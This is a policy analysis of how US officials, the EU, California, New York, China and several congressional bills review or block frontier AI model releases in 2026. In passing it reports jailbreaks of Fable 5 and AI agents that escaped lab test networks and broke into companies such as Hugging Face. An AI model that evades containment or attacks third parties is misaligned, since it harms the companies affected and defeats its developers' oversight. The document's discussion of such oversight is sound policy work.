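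This would combine some advantages of officials and private auditors. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with classified work, and their employees are not on the civil-service pay scale. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the labs they would assess for money. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. Time could be the bigger constraint, since the order gives the government no more than 30 days with a model before selected partners receive it.

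The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for those "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to the most capable models. The order sets no public criteria, so a hospital or power company that the government turned down could not tell whether the reason was weak security or a lack of connections. NIST would write the criteria after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and would base them on what an organisation does. This half of the proposal is easier to adopt, because publishing the criteria need not reveal anything about the classified tests.

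The research centres would be more independent of the labs than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The NSA itself sponsors one of the centres the Federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the threshold was wrong. The government could avoid this by choosing a centre with a different sponsor and having it send its findings to the congressional intelligence committees as well as to the NSA.

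## How the United States has reviewed new models since June 2026

No federal law requires a company to let officials review a model before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed at the start of June 2026, describes such reviews as voluntary. Later that month, however, his administration caused Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to hold back another. The administration finished the detailed framework for the reviews in August but did not publish it.

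### From a reporting duty to voluntary tests

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on their largest models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later chose. Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, but it gave officials no say over releases. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

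Voluntary testing continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 with the body that became CAISI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. That month, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that the government needed no coercive powers and could test models without "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions".

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the White House's new policy to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony because he worried the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

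Reports disagree about whether that draft would have made reviews compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review and formal authority for the government to evaluate models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that the draft differed substantively from the final order only in the length of early access, which implies that the draft was voluntary too. The New York Times also described a voluntary scheme, in which companies would share models 14 to 90 days before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order*. The draft was probably voluntary. But officials had argued for weeks over how mandatory the scheme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, so reporters may have heard about different versions.

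### The June order

The White House order of 2 June gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

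A lab can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies as a covered model. If it does, the lab can let officials use it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the lab's secrets. The lab and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so they can strengthen their defences against hackers. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that covered models could help.

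The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. If a lab gave officials a model on 1 March and they took the full period, partners could have it on 31 March. The order sets no limit on how long partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The review also covers only models that are good at hacking. A model that deceived its users or could help make a biological weapon would not qualify on those grounds alone, although CAISI's separate agreements cover biological and chemical weapons. The order sets no standard that a model must meet and gives officials no instructions for handling one they find alarming. It also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not rely on it to sue over a review that ran past 30 days.

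Section 3(c) prohibits using that part of the order to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. NYU Stern's article interprets the clause as ruling out "an FDA for AI", but points out that the same section sets up the kind of benchmark a mandatory scheme would need.

The clause limits only what officials can do under its own section, and a later section preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. But the Commerce Department already had powers under export-control law, and it used them against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

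The table sets out the main cases from June to September.

| Models | What the government used | How long it took | Known changes | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls, three days after release | 18 days until officials lifted all the controls | A new filter on Fable 5 | Anthropic described the fault and the repair |
| GPT-5.6 | A request before release | 13 days from limited to general release | "Many changes", which Altman did not describe | OpenAI disclosed the request and, later, the approval |
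| GPT-6 Astra | A voluntary review before release | Not public | Not public | Altman confirmed that the review had happened |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before launching Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic spent weeks attacking the model's safeguards with the help of the US government, UK AISI and private testers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 5.21 pm on 12 June, the company received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

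The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which turned out to be the one Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic objected that such a narrow fault did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

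According to Anthropic, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could write the same demonstration attack as Fable 5. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable did little to keep that ability from them. Officials may have been more worried about what people would find next. That worry would have been reasonable, because UK AISI's testers were still making progress against Fable's safeguards when the model went on sale. But export controls were a poor way to address it, because American criminals could use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals could. The directive stopped Americans too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

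On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day with its new filter. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The agreement behind the models' return covered much more than that filter. In a letter to Anthropic seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, noted that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. His department reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised publicly to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to show them its reports on hackers before publishing them.

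Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). His description could cover almost any safety, security or political demand. The public had to rely on Anthropic to learn what had been wrong with the model, and the company had an interest in making the fault look small.

The shutdown also hurt users who had done nothing wrong. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's government chaperone* reports that the NSA lost access to Mythos in the middle of testing it. A legal start-up that used Fable sued the government, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Delaying a launch costs a lab sales, but a recall can also disrupt customers who have built their work around the model, so officials have good reason to raise objections before release if they can.

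### GPT-5.6

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, since before Anthropic withdrew Fable. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, wanted OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

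OpenAI complied on 26 June. About 20 organisations got the model, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Altman wrote in a memo to staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, as quoted by Tech Brew. That would give officials a veto over each customer. Axios's source also spoke of government-approved partners, so the memo is probably closer to what happened.

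The same source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also conceded that such tests cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools, so some official caution was consistent with the company's rating.

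The administration approved a general release on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and the model went on sale on 9 July, after a limited release of 13 days. OpenAI's discussions with officials had begun before 12 June, at least 25 days before the approval.

Smillie reports that Altman dealt with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth". Altman's "many changes" are hard to identify from OpenAI's announcements. The company had already described its safeguards on 26 June, including filters that can pause an answer while a larger model checks it. It had also used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request. OpenAI may have done some of this in response to officials'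 earlier comments and planned some of it all along.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the administration had finished its framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it, and the administration had no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

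The order makes the hacking benchmark secret but does not classify the framework. The official did not dispute this but replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Outsiders know about the contents from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework:

- covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either
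- leaves out open models, and does not restrict them once developers have released them
- limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it
- spreads the review among officials from several parts of the administration.

Exempting open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before release is the last chance to prevent harm from them. Nvidia staff attended the meetings, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who campaigns for open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. This does not prove that he obtained the exemption.

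The limit on employees' access could be the most useful provision. If it applies to the developer's own staff, it is a rare federal check on internal deployment. But it would last only as long as the review, and a lab might have been using the model for months before the review began.

Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Results from a nearly finished model are more likely to hold for the released one, but the lab has less time to fix any faults officials find.

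The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to British testers.

### Astra and later models

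OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an obvious candidate for review because the company had rated it "Critical" for hacking. Shortly before the launch, Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed the model. He did not give the dates of the review or mention any changes.

The launch date gives only a rough idea of how long the review took. Companies went over the finished framework on 4 August and Astra came out in early September, so a review under the final rules could have lasted at most about a month. OpenAI had delayed the launch to examine its own safety practices, and officials may have reviewed the model during that delay without prolonging it.

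The order does not require labs or the government to announce a review. In late August, the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part, although the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore cannot compile a complete list of the reviews between September and December, and officials may have examined a new model even if the lab has not said so.

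### Whether a lab could refuse

Officially, a lab can decline a review without penalty. But the Center for American Progress argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only", because the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other lab. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, similarly wrote in Hyperdimensional that the order had really created an involuntary licensing system, a view he had held since Trump signed it.

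The threat does not explain everything, since OpenAI was already working with officials before they acted against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress describes the administration as punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. That description fits the Fable case poorly, because Anthropic had let officials test Fable's safeguards before launch, and nobody has reported that it ignored a request to wait.

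But that makes the episode more worrying for other labs, because it shows that a company can cooperate and still lose its product three days after launch. The safest course is then to wait until officials explicitly approve the release, as OpenAI did two weeks later.

The pressure varies by company. Anthropic has the least freedom, because Lutnick's letter threatens new controls depending on its future conduct. OpenAI has made no similar commitment in public, but it knows that the Commerce Department can act against a model as capable as Mythos. Tech Brew reports that Meta has also faced pressure to submit its models. Developers of open models, or of closed models well behind the best, appear free to ignore the framework.

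Neither company in these cases refused a review, so it is unclear whether the administration would use export controls against a lab just for releasing a model without one. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. A lab's lawyers cannot estimate the risk of refusing a review if they do not know what would provoke an order. That uncertainty gives a company with billions of dollars at stake a strong reason to agree, so reviews of the most capable closed models are close to compulsory in practice, although the law does not require them.

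### What outsiders can learn about the results

To judge whether the reviews make models safer, outsiders would need to know what standard officials applied, what changes they requested, and the test results before and after. Anthropic published some of this information for Fable 5. Its account supports only the conclusion that government pressure led to a filter against one technique of doubtful importance.

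There is even less evidence about what the reviews of GPT-5.6 and Astra achieved. They may have led to important repairs, or mainly to meetings and paperwork. Altman called them useful, which is some evidence that they were because he had complained about the limited release, but he also needs the same officials to approve his next model.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models on the answers, and a lab that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. Those reasons do not apply to the procedure, which the government could publish while keeping the tests classified.

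CAISI could also have told the public more. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that, a few days after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Ball mentions reports that CAISI's staff spent much of the period after Mythos's announcement under a stop-work order and could not communicate with other agencies. Any ban on publication was either temporary or incomplete, since CAISI assessed a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in July. But results for American models would be much more useful for judging these reviews.

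### Fairness and speed

Companies that helped shape the framework have an advantage over those that have never read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Semafor pointed out that a company without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. OpenAI has been through the process at least twice, but a start-up about to finish its first Mythos-class model would have to plan its launch without knowing what officials will want.

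The reviews fall mostly on the large labs. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably never need one, and open models are exempt, including Chinese models that compete with American ones. Isaac Harris, who runs the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters that it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. Publishing the framework would remove the advantage that secrecy gives incumbents, but their open rivals would still benefit from the exemption.

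Anthropic has particular reason to suspect unfair treatment. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic then received an order with immediate effect, whereas OpenAI received a request. The difference may reflect hostility towards Anthropic, but it may also reflect timing, because Fable was already on sale when officials learned of Amazon's jailbreak. The two companies waited about equally long. Two cases are too few to tell favouritism from circumstance, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

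The think tank worries more that a president could abuse these powers in secret. For example, the government could approve the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. The think tank does not claim that either has happened. A published list of partners, with the reasons for choosing them, would make such abuse much easier to detect.

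Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to how officials had intervened, but neither rejected government involvement altogether. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, with the same rules for every frontier lab. OpenAI said limited releases should not become the long-term default and asked for a "repeatable process".

The delays so far have been significant but not ruinous. If a model sells at a good price for 120 days, as in the earlier example, the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable would cost its developer about 16 per cent of the income from that period, and GPT-5.6's 13-day limited release would cost at most 11 per cent. A full 30-day review followed by a similar period with trusted partners could cost more than a third.

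In late June, Ball predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, and he saw no timetable for one. They approved Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, before the framework was ready. Ball was too pessimistic about the speed, but his complaint about the missing standard still applied, because officials had not published the test that either model had passed.

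## Legal powers to compel access or stop a release

American officials used export controls and requests to hold up models in 2026 because no statute gave them a power designed for that purpose. The European Union and China already have such laws, and members of Congress put forward three strong bills in the last weeks of the year. These laws and bills differ on whether officials can see a company's records and models without its consent, and on what happens to a launch if officials have not decided by the planned date.

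### What the European Commission can demand

Four articles of the EU's AI Act set out the Commission's powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline. The EU AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could settle the matter without a formal demand.

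Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, but only if the documents were not enough to establish compliance or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand access through the company's interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Officials can investigate a systemic risk without first showing that the company broke a rule, so they have considerable freedom in choosing which models to test. But the article is meant for investigating particular models and would be a poor basis for testing every new one.

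Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that testing has revealed, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The same limit applies to a company that gives misleading answers or denies officials access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

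A company can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The US commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic in June had a similar effect, but there was no published procedure and no court designated in advance to hear a complaint.

None of the four articles lets officials enter a company's premises, although EU law already gave the Commission that power in other areas. The Commission has searched offices in competition cases for decades, and under the Digital Services Act it can inspect the premises of very large online platforms and demand explanations of their algorithms.

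The EU's AI Office may be able to inspect a lab indirectly, through its powers over products. Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the Office the powers of a product-safety authority over an AI system, such as a chatbot, if the same company built both the system and its underlying model. Under EU product law, those powers include unannounced visits. But the visit would have to concern the product, and a company could challenge an inspection whose real subject was an unreleased model.

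### The Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time against a leading American lab. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month because of the series of break-ins by their agents.

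Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover those incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. If they are right, the Commission has little power over the tests that caused the damage, even though it can supervise the chatbot a company sells.

The exemption fits some of the models better than others. OpenAI has a strong argument that it covers the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, because the company never meant to release that model. But OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale that same month, so it is harder to describe work on that model as taking place before it reached the market. OpenAI could answer that the tested version, which was less likely to refuse requests, was a different model that no customer ever had.

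Under Article 2(8), the exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This may not help the Commission, even though the agents reached real companies, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory. Neither of the companies running the agents planned for them to attack anyone.

The Commission would do better to concentrate on the models already on sale. Article 55 obliges the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, keep the model and its infrastructure secure, and report serious incidents. If agents can escape from a lab's test network, that is evidence of how well the lab meets those duties, whichever model escaped. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine only on 2 August 2026, after most of the known break-ins. A company would therefore contest any fine for its conduct in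 the spring or early summer, though it would not have that defence if it misled the Commission in the autumn.

No court has interpreted the exemption. A broad reading would put much of any lab's internal testing outside European supervision until the lab decided to sell a product.

### California and New York

The American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

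No state official approves the framework or the model, and the company can publish its transparency report on launch day. If it breaks the law, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That sum is a weak deterrent for the lab in the earlier example, which would lose $500 million by waiting a month, though a public lawsuit might worry its investors and customers more.

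The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the 2026 amendments removed the prohibition and made the law similar to California's. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

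Even under the original prohibition, a developer would not have needed anyone's permission to release a model. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state could have sued if the developer judged badly.

Neither law covers every alarming event. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury, or a catastrophe that has already begun. Even without such harm, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a company and stole passwords without hurting anyone might therefore fall outside the definition, as might a failed safety test, however bad the result.

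*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a requirement lets officials hold a company to what it promises in its framework, but the company decides how much to promise.

### China's review before public launch

China has the main working example of state approval. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost any chatbot. Although the official term means "filing" rather than "licence", a company cannot lawfully launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

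The company first assesses itself. A technical standard from February 2024 tells it what to examine:

- It must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
- It must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it puts 1,000 of them to the model, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer.

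The questions cover 31 risks. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others include stolen trade secrets, invasions of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible, because otherwise a company could pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything political.

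The company sends the regulator's provincial office its results, its question bank, its list of blocked keywords and accounts that officials can use to test the service. The provincial office runs its own checks and passes the file to Beijing. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that officials had carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The employee said the company failed at first without being sure why, asked its competitors for advice, and passed on the second attempt after a process that took months.

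By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier under these rules, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 showed. This is good evidence that prior approval need not cripple an industry.

China's approval system is much weaker evidence that approval can catch dangerous models. Officials mostly examine what a chatbot says, which they can do quickly with a list of questions. Testing whether an agent can take over a company's network may require days of computing and people to read the records. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a lab can run a powerful agent internally without filing anything. The Hangzhou company had to guess why it had failed, and American labs were in a similar position in June, when nobody had told them what standard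 their models had to meet.

### How Congress came to three bills

For most of 2026, Congress mainly argued over how much power the states would have to give up in return for a federal law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have blocked state AI laws for three years. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, found that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also have established CAISI in statute, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary.

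Unlike the state laws, the draft did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident, though its definition did not require actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

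Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes that as fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The title page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* says the bill would provide for federal oversight of both "development and deployment". It would apply to a company as soon as the company began training a model above the compute threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so a lab could not avoid the bill's requirements by keeping the model for its own staff.

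The July bill would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days. A final order would generally last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

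In the Senate, a July bill published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and define frontier models by how well they perform, or could be modified to perform, tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The September draft, which included a power to block unsafe models, would also have placed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state laws, Stan reported.

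Anthropic also circulated a draft, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. This is a critic's reading, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public support for a statutory power to block unsafe models.

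By December the leading proposals no longer included an override of state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would displace stronger state laws.

### SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
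|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | Discussion draft, 2 December | Announced for introduction, 3 December | Revision of the July bill |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
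| Models covered | Frontier models, before internal or public use | Advanced models, before release | In July, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What a model needs | It must meet federal safety standards | It must have the government's approval | No binding federal standard |
| How officials stop it | The commerce secretary blocks the release | They withhold approval | They use a power to block dangerous models |

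The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023. Its sponsors released an outline in November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then claim damages without proving that anyone at the lab intended the break-in.

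It goes further than Altman did in one respect, by letting CAISI hold a company to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what the company puts into developing a model. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability growth. Officials could count a lab's chips and tell it to use no more than twice last year's computing power, for example, but there is no agreed unit for measuring capability growth.

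The SAFE draft's greatest weakness is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Some delay is reasonable, since the government has to write standards and recruit evaluators. But evaluators don't need finished standards to read incident records and watch tests, so Congress could give them that access earlier.

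Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. That is a fair description of the outcome, but a statute could add what the administration's version lacks, such as public criteria and a right to appeal. Private verification organisations would do the testing, so the government would base its decision largely on their evidence.

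The revised FRONTIER Act also uses private testers but is the least prescriptive. It has no binding standard, so if a verification organisation reported that a model was bad at refusing dangerous requests, the company could lawfully disagree about whether that mattered. Officials would then have to decide whether the danger was great enough to intervene. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one, although Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

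Hashim and colleagues rank SAFE as the strongest of the three. It is the strongest on access, because evaluators working on site would learn things that no submitted report contains. MONITOR is arguably stronger on release, because a company would have to wait for the government's answer before releasing a model.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, which helps the bills' sponsors, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. SAFE's one Republican sponsor therefore matters more than a single sponsor usually would, but is far from enough to pass it.

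### One failed test under five sets of rules

Suppose a Californian lab with $3 billion in yearly revenue trains a model well above the European and Californian compute thresholds. Its engineers start using the model in May. In June, the lab tests the model and finds that it can guide people without scientific training through most of the work of making a chemical weapon. New filters block this guidance only half the time. The lab still plans to start selling the model on 1 July. Assume also that all three bills have become law and taken full effect.

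| Rules | Would officials know before 1 July? | Could they stop the launch? | Could they stop staff using the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Perhaps, if they had already asked | They could request a restriction and fine a refusal | Unclear, because of the research exemption |
| California's SB 53 | Not necessarily | No | No |
| SAFE | Yes, from evaluators on site | Yes | Yes, if the model had failed the standard |
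| MONITOR | Yes, from the application for approval | Yes, by doing nothing | Approval concerns release, so probably not |
| FRONTIER | Probably, from a verification organisation | Yes, if the danger justified an order | Yes, if the July power over internal use survived |

A lab that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promises to send the AI Office a safety report by the time it puts a model on the market, though in some cases it may send the full version up to 15 working days later. Officials might therefore read about the chemical test only around launch day. They could then demand documents, run their own test and ask the lab to keep the model off the European market, but the lab could sell the model while they did so. If it refused a request to withdraw the model, it would risk a fine of up to about $90 million.

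California could do less. The failed test is probably not a reportable incident, because nobody was hurt. The lab would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model, and the Attorney General could sue if the lab had promised in its framework never to release such a model. A lab with a vaguer framework might have broken no law. This gives labs a reason to promise little, although California requires them to describe their thresholds and safeguards in some detail.

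Under SAFE, evaluators could have tested the model in April, before the engineers started using it, and would have been on site when the June result came in. The secretary could block the release until the filters worked. In the bill's first 18 months, however, the secretary would have only the emergency power, and the lab could argue that a launch three weeks away posed no immediate danger.

If the revision keeps July's wording, the FRONTIER Act would lead to the same argument over whether a catastrophic risk is "imminent" when a model could help someone make a weapon but nobody has yet tried. The government would say the risk becomes imminent the day the public gets access, while the lab would say a customer would still need months, materials and luck. A court might accept either view, so Congress should say which it means. If the secretary won, a provisional order followed by a full-length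 final one could hold the model back for about 135 days before the final order needed renewal.

MONITOR avoids that argument, because the lab would have to show that its model deserved approval. But this would also delay harmless models. Suppose ten labs each submit six models a year and each review takes one team 30 days. The 60 applications would keep five teams busy all year. A regulator with three teams could review about 36, and the other 24 models, most of them probably safe, would have to wait. Under FRONTIER, the same shortage of staff would let those 24 models, including any dangerous ones, go on sale without close attention from officials.

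Congress could reduce both problems by setting a deadline that officials may extend only by giving written reasons. A model that passed a short first test would go on sale at the deadline, and one that failed, like the imaginary lab's, would stay off the market until the company fixed it.

### Whether a bar on release restrains speech

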